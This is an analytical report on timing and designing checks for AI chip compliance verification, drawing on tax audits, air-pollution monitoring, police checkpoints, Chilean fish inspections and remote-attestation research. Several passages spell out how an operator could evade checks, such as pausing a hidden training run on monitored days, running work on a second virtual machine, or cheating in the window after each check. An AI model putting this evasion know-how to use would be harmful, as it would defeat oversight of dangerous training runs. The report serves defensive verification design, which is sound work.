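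Some researchers think a tax office can manage without random audits. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, trained an algorithm on Italian audits that officials had selected. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. This is good evidence that biased data can still improve selection, but weaker evidence that such data are enough for a long time, since a model cannot learn much about a type of taxpayer that officials never audit, and evaders may change their methods.

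The share of audits chosen at random has to be fairly large to detect rare cheating. If 1% of low-scoring cases are violations, the tax office needs 299 random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A chip verifier with only 50 operators to check would have to sample individual chips or computing jobs to reach 299.

Deterring cheating also takes many random audits. Suppose a verifier has 20 inspections for 100 sites, sends 15 to the highest-scoring sites and draws the other five at random from the remaining 85. Each of those sites has about a 6% chance of a visit, far below the 25% or 33% threshold in the earlier example with a 300-million-dollar penalty. The verifier could raise the penalty, but if the law or an operator's assets cap it, it may be better to base the odds of inspection on the operator's past behavior.

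### Making the next check depend on the last

Joseph Greenberg's *Avoiding Tax Avoidance* (1984) and Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) both develop schemes of this kind. Harrington wanted to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though regulators rarely inspected or fined them.

In an example with invented numbers, an operator gains $1 million for every quarter in which it cheats at a site. It keeps this gain even if caught, and the maximum fine is $2 million. Each check reveals any cheating in that quarter. The deterrence threshold is therefore a 50% chance of a check each quarter, so a verifier that checks every site at a flat rate of 17.5% deters nobody.

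Harrington's scheme divides the sites into two groups:

1. Sites in good standing have a 5% chance of a check each quarter. A site caught cheating pays no fine but goes on a watch list.
2. Sites on the watch list have a 30% chance of a check. A site caught cheating there pays $2 million and stays on the list.
3. A watched site that passes a check has a one in six chance of returning to good standing. For an honest site, that works out at 5% a quarter.

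An operator in good standing cheats, because a 5% risk of going on the list is worth taking for $1 million. On the list, the calculation changes. Cheating there brings an average of $1 million − 30% × $2 million = $0.4 million, but it forfeits any chance of release that quarter. Release is valuable because it lets the operator cheat cheaply again. If a is the quarterly chance that a cheat in good standing is caught, r the chance that an honest watched site is released, and δ the value today of a dollar next quarter, good standing is worth

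D = G / (1 − δ(1 − a − r))

more than a place on the list. With a and r at 5% and δ at 0.99, D is about $9.2 million. A 5% chance of gaining that next quarter is worth about $0.45 million today, which is more than the $0.4 million from cheating, so watched operators comply. As sites enter and leave the list at the same rate, half of them are on it at any time. The verifier checks 17.5% of sites a quarter on average and gets half of them to comply, where a flat rate would get none.

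Greenberg's scheme adds a third group. Taxpayers caught cheating in the second group move to the third permanently, and the tax office audits them every time. If taxpayers are patient, this threat lets the office keep cheating very low with few audits, and in equilibrium the third group is empty.

In the chip example, suppose the verifier checks 20% of sites in good standing and 5% of watched sites. A watched site that passes a check returns to good standing, which is worth about $23 million, while one that fails faces permanent supervision, which is worth nothing. Watched operators therefore comply, even though they are checked less often than operators in good standing. On average, the verifier checks 8% of sites, and one site in five is cheating.

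That would be a poor result for a treaty against dangerous training runs, though it may be tolerable for smoke or income tax. Both schemes leave operators in good standing free to cheat, because behaving well while on the list gives them another opportunity to cheat. To deter everyone, being on the list has to hurt honest operators too.

Suppose being on the list costs an operator $0.5 million a quarter in lost computing time and extra staff. The verifier checks 10% of the sites in good standing and fines any cheats it finds there $2 million. Cheating in good standing then brings in $0.8 million on average after the fine, but carries a 10% risk of joining the list, which costs about $8.4 million over the operator's stay. Discounted to today, that risk costs about $0.83 million, so cheating is no longer profitable. Under the checking and release rules from the two-group example, watched operators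 also do slightly better by complying.

| Scheme, with fines capped at twice the quarterly gain | Average share of sites checked each quarter | Share of sites cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 17.5% | 100% |
| Flat rate just above the threshold | just over 50% | 0% |
| Harrington's two groups | 17.5% | 50% |
| Greenberg's three groups | 8% | 20% |
| Two groups, with a costly watch list | 10% | 0% |

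The savings depend heavily on operators being patient. In the two-group example, watched operators start cheating again if they value money a quarter from now about 2.4% less than money today. In the three-group example, a 2% discount is enough. The average stay on the list is 20 quarters, or five years, a very long time in AI.

The schemes also assume that checking will continue and that cheating is worth about the same each quarter. A company that expects one forbidden model to win it the market, or a government that intends to leave the treaty next year, has little reason to protect its good standing. A false alarm also subjects an honest operator to closer, more expensive checks for years. Conditional checking therefore looks useful against repeated, moderate violations, such as hiding a few servers or understating computing use, but much less useful against a single decisive training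 run.

### Cracking down on part of a population

A verifier with too few checks to deter everyone can also concentrate them on an arbitrary part of the population. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) illustrates this with a town of 100 people. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, all the potential criminals offend, and the crime rate is 50%. Now suppose half the town has brown eyes, half has blue, and eye colour is unrelated to crime. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and no one else, only the blue-eyed potential criminals offend, and the crime rate falls to 25%.

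This works because a check has no effect on someone whose chance of being caught stays below their threshold. Spreading checks thinly wastes them, and so does checking people much more than their threshold requires. Eeckhout and colleagues show that police who want to minimise crime on a fixed budget need at most two levels of checking, and sometimes only one, depending on how the temptation to offend varies across the population.

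The same arithmetic applies to the chip sites with a 50% threshold. If the verifier spreads 26 checks a quarter evenly over 100 sites, each has a 26% chance of a check, and every site cheats. If it announces that it will make all 26 checks among a particular 50 sites, each of those has a 52% chance and complies. Harrington's scheme needs fewer checks to get half the sites to comply, but this kind of crackdown works even on an operator that cares only about the current quarter.

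The theory holds only if people know whether they are in the crackdown group and cannot leave it. People can't easily change their eye colour, but a company can move a training run to another building or wait until the crackdown ends. For chips, the verifier would have to crack down on every site an operator has, for longer than the operator could put off the forbidden work. Even then, it would be telling the remaining operators that they were free to cheat. If inspectors are scarce early in an agreement, crackdowns seem suited to violations where halving the number is worthwhile.

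### Audits that show a cheat what the auditor misses

All these calculations assumed that a check finds whatever is there. Real audits vary greatly in depth, and tax offices have strong reasons to choose shallow ones. The IRS conducted around 85% of its audits of individuals by post in 2023, whereas in the 1990s it conducted more than 80% face to face. Boning and colleagues estimate that a face-to-face audit costs $6,418 on average and a postal audit $564.

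In Rwanda, narrow tax audits seem to have made firms less honest. *Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2021) compared companies that the tax authority audited in 2015 with similar companies that it did not audit. Comprehensive audits, in which officials visited the firm and examined its books and transactions, raised reported taxable income by 28.5% the following year. Narrow audits, mostly done from a desk and often confined to a single item, had no significant effect at first, but from the second year they lowered reported income by 23.5%.

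Kotsogiannis and colleagues suggest that when an auditor examines only one part of a firm's accounts and misses income hidden in another, the firm concludes that the authority doesn't know about that income and hides more. They cite similar evidence from the United States, where Brian Erard and colleagues found that desk audits reduced later compliance among the self-employed by 7% to 8%, while comprehensive audits raised the tax they reported by around 40%.

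The Rwandan authority chose whom to audit by risk, so firms that received desk audits may have differed from their matches in ways the data do not show. The laboratory experiment in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-Audit Tax Compliance* (2022), by Matthias Kasper and James Alm, avoids this problem by varying how much hidden income an audit uncovered. Effective audits made people more compliant afterwards, and ineffective ones made them less compliant. This supports the explanation from Rwanda, although players in a laboratory risk only small sums.

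Random audits provide similar evidence. Løyland and colleagues describe work by Norman Gemmell and Marisa Ratto, who found that taxpayers became more compliant after auditors caught them and less compliant after auditors cleared them. The cleared group would have included both honest people and evaders whose methods had worked, so the result does not show which of them became less compliant.

Norway's postal audits were cheap and still improved compliance for years, which seems to contradict all this. One reason may be that they examined the same deductions that people were tempted to inflate. Another is that the tax office usually did not contact people whose claims it accepted. Most of them never knew they had been audited, so an evader whose false claim was accepted learned nothing from the audit. Even a letter asking people to recheck their deductions can be worth its cost. *Comparing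 compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2024) found that a postal audit reduced deductions five times as much as such a letter, but cost about five times as much.

Shallow checks therefore do not always backfire. The danger is greatest when a cheater knows that a check has happened and what it covered, and sees that it missed the violation. This is an inference from tax audits, but the mechanism carries over directly to automated attestation, which could easily meet all three conditions. The operator receives every request, the reply format is public, and an operator running hidden work on a second virtual machine can see that the verifier has not reacted.

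Frequent reports would let an operator learn this quickly. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the reports can expose its hidden work, each with a 5% probability, and a 50% chance that they cannot. If 50 reports pass without a reaction, Bayes' rule reduces its belief that they can to about 7%. With hourly reports, that takes just over two days. After that, further reports hardly deter it, even if the verifier still counts each one as a 5% chance of detection.

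A verifier could slow this learning by making unannounced changes to what the reports measure, or by delaying its reaction to a suspicious report, as long as it still acts before the forbidden run finishes. Clean reports would not justify fewer physical inspections.

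## How polluters, drivers and traders learn an inspection schedule

A chip operator can learn both when checks happen and what they miss, and how quickly it learns depends partly on what the verifier discloses. The verifier can publish the odds of a visit but keep the dates secret, for example by announcing that each site has a 20% chance of a visit every month. It can also publish the dates, whether they were drawn using those odds or set by some other rule, but this tells every operator when it is safe to cheat. If the verifier publishes neither, operators may still work out the pattern from the visits they receive.

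### A published calendar for air monitors

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter controls on their factories and can lose highway funding. Most monitors draw air through a filter, which staff collect and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites sample the air only one day in six, and it posts the dates for the coming year on its website.

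In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to compare air quality between monitored days and the other five days in each six-day cycle. Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

The calendar almost certainly causes the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the sites that monitored one day in six closed, the gap around them disappeared. Pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and barely changed on the others, so polluters seem to have been cutting emissions on monitoring days rather than moving them to other days.

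The gap was much larger than average, at over 7%, when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. There was no gap when the level had been far below the limit. Readings from earlier months made no difference, so someone was reacting within about a month, and only when the county risked breaking the limit. Zou suspects that local governments helped, because they see the readings and suffer if the county fails. They were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on monitoring days. That accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so the warnings probably explain little of the gap.

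Polluters also differed in how easily they could respond. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can shift production between days. Coal power plants often run around the clock, and Zou notes that adjusting their operations to fit a monitoring calendar would be very costly.

A training run is probably more like a wood-product plant, since an operator can save a partly trained model, stop, and resume later. The hidden run in Gloria Z's example needs 116 days of computing. If it paused every sixth day, when the verifier checks, it would finish in about 139 days, assuming that stopping and restarting takes no time. An operator also controls all its own chips, while a county's smoke comes from many firms that would have to coordinate. An operator could therefore exploit a published calendar much more thoroughly than American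 counties did.

More frequent monitoring reduced the problem even though the dates were still public. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did find signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor. The EPA did not assign frequencies at random, so other differences between the sites may have contributed. But more frequent checks should also reduce cheating with chips, because pausing for every check takes more time when there are more of them. Pausing one day in three would stretch the 116-day run to 174 days. More checks may not cost the verifier proportionately more. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a site every day cost about twice as much as running it one day in six ($41,000 a year compared with $21,000).

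Zou had no random schedule to study but discusses one as a remedy. Giving sites only short notice would be difficult because staff have to handle the filters. Drawing a year's random dates in advance would be easier, but local governments would need to know them and might tell the polluters. Remote attestation avoids this risk of a leak because a computer can choose the moment and send the request itself. Inspecting a data centre still carries the risk, because anyone who books travel or arranges access could leak the date.

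Secret dates also fail if the party being checked can choose to be unavailable. Local governments run many American air monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the government had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters that behaved this way in 14 metropolitan areas. A chip operator could likewise blame a missing report on maintenance or a network fault. A verifier would need to limit such excuses and look for outages that coincide with its requests.

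### Drivers who discovered the checkpoints

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan hardly ever checked for drunk driving before 2010, and drivers had no schedule to consult, so they learned about a new campaign mainly by encountering its checkpoints. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment, run with the police, that covered 223 police stations over two rounds. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints at the best place, some rotated among the three on random days, and some held none. Stations with checkpoints held one, two or three a week for one to three months.

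In areas with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36% over the campaign and the following 90 days combined. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The study's abstract lists reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but its tables show that those figures are averages over both designs. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were rarer.

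Drivers adapted over a few weeks. Surveyors at the checkpoints recorded an average of 1.26 drunk drivers caught per night. At fixed checkpoints this number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign, while at rotating ones it hardly changed. Police also caught fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed places they checked more often. Since accidents did not fall significantly in those areas, Banerjee and colleagues conclude that many drivers had changed routes.

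Soon after the campaign, the researchers scheduled one last checkpoint in every area, at the second-best place, and 109 stations held it. Where checkpoints had rotated, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign. They also caught fewer where all the earlier checkpoints had been on a different road, although this effect wore off within about 39 days. Drivers who had met the police on one road seem to have assumed that a nearby road was risky too. Checks in one place can therefore deter cheating in an unchecked place for a while, as long as nobody knows it is unchecked.

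Banerjee and colleagues used the results to estimate how drivers learn and simulated other ways to use 20 checkpoints. Drivers initially expected a crackdown to last only a few days. Given those beliefs, the best plan was to spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 60% of them away from the main road, which cut drunk driving by 67%. Publicly announcing the campaign in advance raised the reduction to 72%. If drivers already knew from long experience how likely checkpoints were and how long campaigns lasted, an announced campaign eliminated drunk driving, as long as every road had some chance of a checkpoint.

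The 100% is a rough figure because it depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting the police. But the simulations show why announcing a campaign can help the police. The announcement raises the risk that drivers perceive on every road without telling them which road is safe that night. Banerjee and colleagues compare this with the United States, where some police forces announce the exact place and hours of a checkpoint. They did not simulate announcements that specific, which would let a drunk driver take another road.

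The police held only about 63% of the checkpoints the researchers had scheduled, and were less reliable at stations that were supposed to hold three a week. If data-centre inspectors missed visits at that rate, operators could eventually notice that the real odds of inspection were lower than the published ones.

### Fish sellers who learned the days and the loopholes

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment in which the national fisheries service let the researchers randomise its inspections of street markets in 2015. Sellers work in groups that move together between markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 39 of the 106 groups on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. They did not visit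 the other 23. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Surveyors posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake, so the researchers could measure cheating without relying on the inspectors.

Unpredictable inspections lowered the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable inspections lowered it by six points, which could be chance. The 19-point estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about one to 38 points, but the difference between the two schedules is statistically significant. The unpredictable schedule required inspectors to be on call for longer.

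Under the predictable schedule, sellers seem to have moved their hake sales to markets and weekdays without inspections. In the second half of the month, the same seller was more likely to offer hake where no inspector had come than where one had. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service itself chose which of a group's markets to visit.

The sellers also learned how to pass an inspection. Some kept the hake out of sight in a cooler. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban, an excuse that inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks, and after a fourth visit virtually all were.

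Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak combine both kinds of learning in a model. A seller begins with a guess about the daily chance of a visit, worth as much evidence as α₀ days with a visit and α₁ days without. By day t, after Y visits, the estimate is

θ = (α₀ + Y) / (α₀ + α₁ + t − 1).

Let v be the gain from selling hake, Ω the fine, θ the seller's estimate of the risk of a fine when selling openly, c the cost of a trick to avoid the fine, and g(Y) the chance that the trick works, which rises with the number of visits Y. Selling openly is worth v − Ωθ, and selling with a trick is worth v − Ωθ(1 − g(Y)) − c. Each visit raises θ, but the seller also learns from it how to escape the fine.

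In their simulations, the fine is 18 times the average gain, a trick costs a tenth of that gain, and an experienced seller's tricks work 70% of the time. A seller with an average gain who knows no tricks stops selling once θ passes 1/18, or 5.6%. An experienced seller with the same gain continues until θ passes 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, so learning the tricks triples the deterrence threshold.

That could make frequent inspections counterproductive for a time, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that it did. Two visits a week lowered hake sales by seven points and one visit a week by 16. But a gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if frequency made no difference, so the experiment doesn't establish that fewer visits work better. It gives some reason to doubt that doubling the number of identical visits will double their effect. In the model, more frequent visits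 deter more once sellers have learned all the tricks.

Unpredictability is not always best in the model, either. If there are too few inspectors to deter sales in both of a group's markets, concentrating on one and giving up on the other works better in the long run, for the same reason that Eeckhout and colleagues recommend crackdowns.

### What an audit teaches about the next one

The Chilean sellers took a visit as a sign that more were coming, but players in laboratory tax games often declare less income immediately after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice.

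One possible explanation is the soldiers' reasoning, a form of the gambler's fallacy in which people think a random event has become less likely because it has just happened. Another is loss repair, an attempt to win back the money the audit cost. A third is that people judge the risk of an audit by how easily they remember the last one, though a fresh memory should, if anything, make another audit seem more likely.

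None of these explanations has held up well. In *The bomb-crater effect of tax audits* (2017), Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro asked players to estimate the chance of an audit and identified those who revised their estimates correctly. Those players still complied less just after an audit, which the gambler's fallacy can't explain. Kasper and Alm, in a separate experiment from the one on ineffective audits, tested all three explanations and found no bomb-crater effect. They compared the change in what audited players declared with the change among unaudited players over the same rounds. Without that comparison, a general decline in honesty during the game can look like a reaction to audits.

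Laboratory games may also be a poor guide to real audits because the players have less to learn. Norway's audits seem to have worked partly by teaching people the rules. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) notes that this can't happen in the standard game, where players already know the tax rates and penalties.

Whether relaxing after an audit is a mistake depends on the schedule. If a verifier draws dates at random but visits each site exactly once a year, an operator visited in February can be sure of ten months without another visit, more than enough for a 116-day run. The verifier can make relaxing a mistake by using a memoryless schedule, in which the chance of a check in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was.

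Among real taxpayers, an audit's result seems to matter as much as its timing. In *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, Gemmell and Ratto argue that British taxpayers complied less after auditors cleared them and more after auditors caught them, because the audit had changed their view of the risk. For some taxpayers, the change was clearest after the audit ended and they knew the result. A chip verifier might therefore do better to delay telling operators that they passed, although honest operators would reasonably want to know.

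Large companies are the taxpayers most like chip operators, and they appear to plan around audits. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, used American tax and financial records to follow corporations after an audit. The corporations avoided tax more and more aggressively for a few years, then pulled back sharply. DeBacker and colleagues think the firms were responding strategically as they updated their estimate of the audit risk. A company might behave this way if it thought another audit was unlikely at first but more likely as the years passed. The study was not an experiment, so other changes after an audit may have contributed, but the pattern is a reason to avoid regular gaps between inspections of a data centre.

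### Publishing the odds without the dates

None of the field studies compares the same random schedule with its dates public and secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulation based loosely on the European Union's rules for large online platforms. A company reports a figure, such as a rate between 0 and 100%, in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks four randomly chosen rounds against the true figures. With evidence from 1,000 cases, the auditor flags any report wrong by more than about 3.1 percentage points.

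One simulated company knew the four audit dates. It reported honestly in those rounds and overstated the figure by five points in the other eight. The auditor did not catch it in any of 30 runs. Burnat and Davidson then kept the dates secret and tested two simple ways of cheating. The auditor caught a company that overstated its figure in every round in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds. It also caught a company that guessed four dates and was honest only on those in every run, after an average of 2.1 rounds.

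The second company had almost no chance. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, and only a perfect guess would have saved it. A more cautious cheat would do better, as a short calculation shows. If the auditor checks four secret rounds out of 12 and always recognises a false report, the detection probability depends on how many rounds the company falsifies:

| Rounds falsified, out of 12 | Chance of detection, dates secret | Chance of detection, dates published |
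|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 86% | 0% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 0% |

In every row, the company can know the odds of an audit without becoming less likely to be caught. Publishing those odds may also help deter a company that would otherwise underestimate the risk. Publishing the dates, however, reduces the detection probability to zero for any violation that fits into the eight rounds without an audit. Keeping the dates secret helps most against violations that take a long time, as a large training run usually would.

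Operators may doubt that a verifier is following its published odds. The verifier could respond by releasing the dates of past checks, so that outsiders could compare them with those odds. This would carry little risk on a memoryless schedule, because past dates don't help predict future ones.

Secrecy doesn't help if the check is too weak. Burnat and Davidson also simulated a company that based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The smaller sample widened the auditor's margin of error to about 9.8 points, so a five-point overstatement passed every time and would have passed even if the auditor had checked every round. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught this company at the first audit, though it would also flag an honest company with only 100 cases to report. Under another policy, the auditor checked every remaining round after finding a suspicious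 gap. The company that knew the dates never triggered this policy, because its reports were perfect whenever the auditor looked. Verifiers that base the next check on the result of the last one, as in Harrington's scheme, would have the same problem if the routine dates leaked.

The simulation is much simpler than a real contest between a company and its auditor. Burnat and Davidson specify no gains from cheating and no consequences for being caught, so the companies aren't cheating for profit. The companies also never learn or revise their plans, and Burnat and Davidson don't calculate an equilibrium, the point at which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. The perfect record of the company that knew the dates follows from how they programmed it. The Chilean experiment is better evidence of how people behave, since its sellers had money at stake and had to discover the inspection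 days for themselves.

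## Attestation timing in small networked devices

Much of the research on when to attest concerns electricity meters, sensors, cameras and other small networked devices. The threat to these devices is usually malware that an outsider has planted, and the owner does the checking. With AI chips the owner is the suspect, which weakens some of the defences. But the gap between reports is a problem in both cases, because malware can leave before a report and return after it.

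*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of a city whose sensors measure electricity use. If the operator attests the sensors once a day or once per billing period, malware can falsify readings between checks and restore the original software just before the next one. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

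Even when checks are randomly timed, malware may be able to watch the connection that carries requests to the device and erase itself when one arrives. An AI chip operator could likewise pause hidden work on receiving a request, if it can do so before the verifier expects an answer. Surprise remote checks therefore need a short reply deadline as well as a secret date.

Engineers also disagree widely about how often to check. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no practical standard for the interval in earlier studies. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, checks every two seconds by default, while Hsu and colleagues chose 30 minutes to an hour for their system.

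### Devices that measure themselves

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, proposed that each device measure its own memory on a timer and save the results until the verifier collects them. No request arrives to warn the malware. At time t, protected code on the device records

M_t = (t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)))

where H(mem_t) is a hash of the memory and MAC_K is an authentication tag that nobody can compute without the secret key K. Only the verifier and the protected code have K. The records sit in ordinary memory, where malware can delete or alter them. But it cannot forge a valid one, so a missing or damaged record is itself a sign of infection.

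The design separates two intervals that are the same in ordinary attestation. The time between measurements limits how long malware can stay without leaving a trace, and the time between collections limits how long the verifier takes to detect it. Collections take very little time. On a 1-gigahertz test board, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took 286 milliseconds, while sending the stored records took 0.015 milliseconds.

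For AI chips, this suggests measuring often and collecting the records less often, as long as the verifier collects them before a forbidden run could finish. A network fault would then delay a report without leaving a gap in the record, so operators could not blame a missed check on the network.

ERASMUS depends on a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise malware could delete an incriminating record, set the clock back, and leave the device, which would then fill the same slot with a clean measurement. A measurement takes seven seconds on an 8-megahertz processor with 10 kilobytes of memory, so a device with an urgent job may need to abort it. Malware could then abort measurements too, and Carpent and colleagues conclude that the verifier would need outside information or a policy to judge which interruptions were justified.

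### The cost of catching every intrusion

A verifier could try to close the gap by measuring so often that no intrusion fits between two measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculated what this would cost. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to enter, do its work and erase itself, which is an eighth of a second at 8 megahertz. The device can then never spend more than a million cycles on its own work before measuring again. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so the share of time left for useful work is less than

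10^6 / (10^6 + 3.6 × 10^6) = 21.7%.

The device would spend almost 80% of its time checking itself. Random intervals don't reduce this share, because even the longest interval would have to be shorter than the fastest intrusion. The million-cycle figure is invented, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon think some real attacks, such as switching on a piece of equipment, would take far fewer cycles.

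This is a good argument against trying to catch every violation, but deterrence only requires catching enough of those that last long enough to be worth committing. If the same device measured itself once an hour, it would spend about 0.01% of its time doing so and still catch any intrusion that lasted longer than an hour. A training run that takes months is much easier to catch than malware that needs an eighth of a second, unless the operator can split the run into short sessions between checks.

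### Recording changes between checks

RATA, De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's solution, records changes as they happen. A small hardware circuit watches for writes to the device's program memory and stores the time of the latest one in a log that software cannot alter. The attestation report covers this log. If the latest change is older than the last authorised update, the verifier knows that the program has stayed the same since then, however long ago the previous check was. Malware must also write to this memory to remove itself, so the circuit logs its removal too.

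A second version, for devices without a reliable clock, logs the verifier's latest challenge instead of the time. Both versions add less than 5% to the hardware of the small processor the researchers built them on. They can also make checks faster. When the log shows no change, the device only has to attest the 32-byte log, which takes about a tenth as long as attesting 4 kilobytes of program memory.

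With a log like this, the timing of checks hardly matters for the changes it covers, because checking more often would only reveal them sooner. But RATA covers only program memory, and its threat model excludes invasive attacks on the hardware, which a chip owner has ample opportunity to attempt. It also logs every restart as a change, so the verifier has to work out which restarts were legitimate.

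On an AI chip, a similar log could show whether anyone had loaded unapproved firmware between two reports. It would probably not reveal the second virtual machine in Gloria Z's example, because an operator can start one without changing the chip's firmware. Detecting that machine would require evidence about what the chip is computing, which is why some proposals include random snapshots of the chip's memory.

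### Malware that moves during a check

Malware can also evade a measurement in progress by moving from memory that the device has not yet measured to memory that it has. The usual defence is to halt all other work until the measurement ends. A method called SMARM avoids the long halt by measuring blocks of memory in a secret random order and letting other tasks run between blocks. Malware that fits in one block and keeps moving escapes a single pass over n blocks with a probability of roughly (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Seven passes reduce the chance to below 0.1%.

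In *SMARM+*, Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) tested the method on a commercial microcontroller that was also running time-critical tasks. With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, the tasks ran almost exactly on schedule, but with 4,096-byte blocks they ran at only about 30% of their intended rate. Smaller blocks require more protected memory to store the secret order. At 1,024 bytes per block, one new variant cut this storage from 576 bytes to 64 but took 7% longer, and another cut it to 16 bytes but took 48% longer.

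SMARM+ randomises the order of work within a check, while ERASMUS can randomise the time between checks. With SMARM+, a check's chance of detecting malware that is present rises from 63% with one pass to over 99.9% with seven. Seven passes take only a few seconds on the test device, so against malware that erases itself before a check, they amount to one check and would all miss malware that left a minute earlier.

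### Fixed, bounded and memoryless intervals

To stop malware from leaving just before each measurement, Carpent and colleagues suggest drawing each interval from a random number generator that starts from the secret key K. If x is the generator's output, the next interval is

T = (x mod (U − L)) + L

so it falls between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The device must also stop other software from reading the timer. The verifier has K, so it can reproduce the schedule and notice a missing record. An owner who extracted K from an AI chip could do the same and would know every future check, which would be a shared failure of the whole schedule.

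The bounds on the interval between checks have a large effect on which violations the checks catch. Suppose the interval averages 24 hours, every check reveals any violation under way, and a violation starts just after a check and lasts v hours. With fixed times, the detection probability is zero if v is less than 24 and 100% otherwise. With intervals spread evenly between L and U hours, it is zero until v reaches L, then rises as (v − L)/(U − L) to 100% at U. With a memoryless schedule, it is 1 − e^(−v/24).

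| Intervals, averaging 24 hours | 6-hour violation | 24-hour violation | 72-hour violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 24 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, 0 to 48 hours | 12.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Random, 12 to 36 hours | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Memoryless | 22% | 63% | 95% |

Checks at fixed times catch a 24-hour violation 100% of the time, but a cheat who stops a few minutes early has no risk of being caught.

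A minimum interval between checks, which a designer might set to avoid interrupting a device twice in quick succession, gives the operator a period after every check when it can cheat undetected. With intervals of 12 to 36 hours, an operator could run forbidden work for just under 12 hours after each check, then stop and wait for the next one. It would be working about half the time, so the 116-day run in Gloria Z's example would take about 232 days, and no check would catch it, however sensitive. The operator only needs to know when the last check happened, and it can see every request that its chips receive. It may even notice a self-measurement if the measurement occupies the processor for several seconds.

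When checks come at random intervals of 0 to 48 hours, a cheat is never completely safe, but the risk of being caught is still lowest just after a check. Only a memoryless schedule keeps that risk constant, so that the cheat gains nothing by choosing when to start.

The disadvantage of a memoryless schedule is that the gaps between checks have no upper limit. About 5% of gaps last longer than three days, so one in 20 of the 72-hour violations in the table goes undetected. Fixed daily checks, by contrast, catch every violation that lasts longer than a day without a pause. A verifier could keep most of the benefits of both schedules by following a memoryless schedule and adding a check whenever 72 hours pass without one. This would increase the number of checks by about 5%. The operator would know in the last hours before an added check that one was coming, but few gaps would last long enough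 for that to matter.

For violations that the operator cannot pause or hide, such as building an unregistered machine hall, checks on fixed dates are good enough and easier to organise.

### Opponents who respond to the schedule

A well-informed cheat will choose its targets and its timing to suit the schedule. Roy, Kadir and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Remote Attestation*, modelled the choice of targets as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it and responds. The defender picks the odds of running each attestation method on each device. The attacker knows these odds and decides which devices to attack. If method m has per-check sensitivity μ_m and the defender runs it with probability p_m, the chance of detecting an attack on a device is

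P = 1 − (1 − μ_1 p_1)(1 − μ_2 p_2)…

with one bracket for each method. A cheap test that catches 20% of attacks and always runs, combined with a thorough one that catches 90% and runs a third of the time, gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. The defender can save money by reserving the thorough test for devices that an attacker would most like to control.

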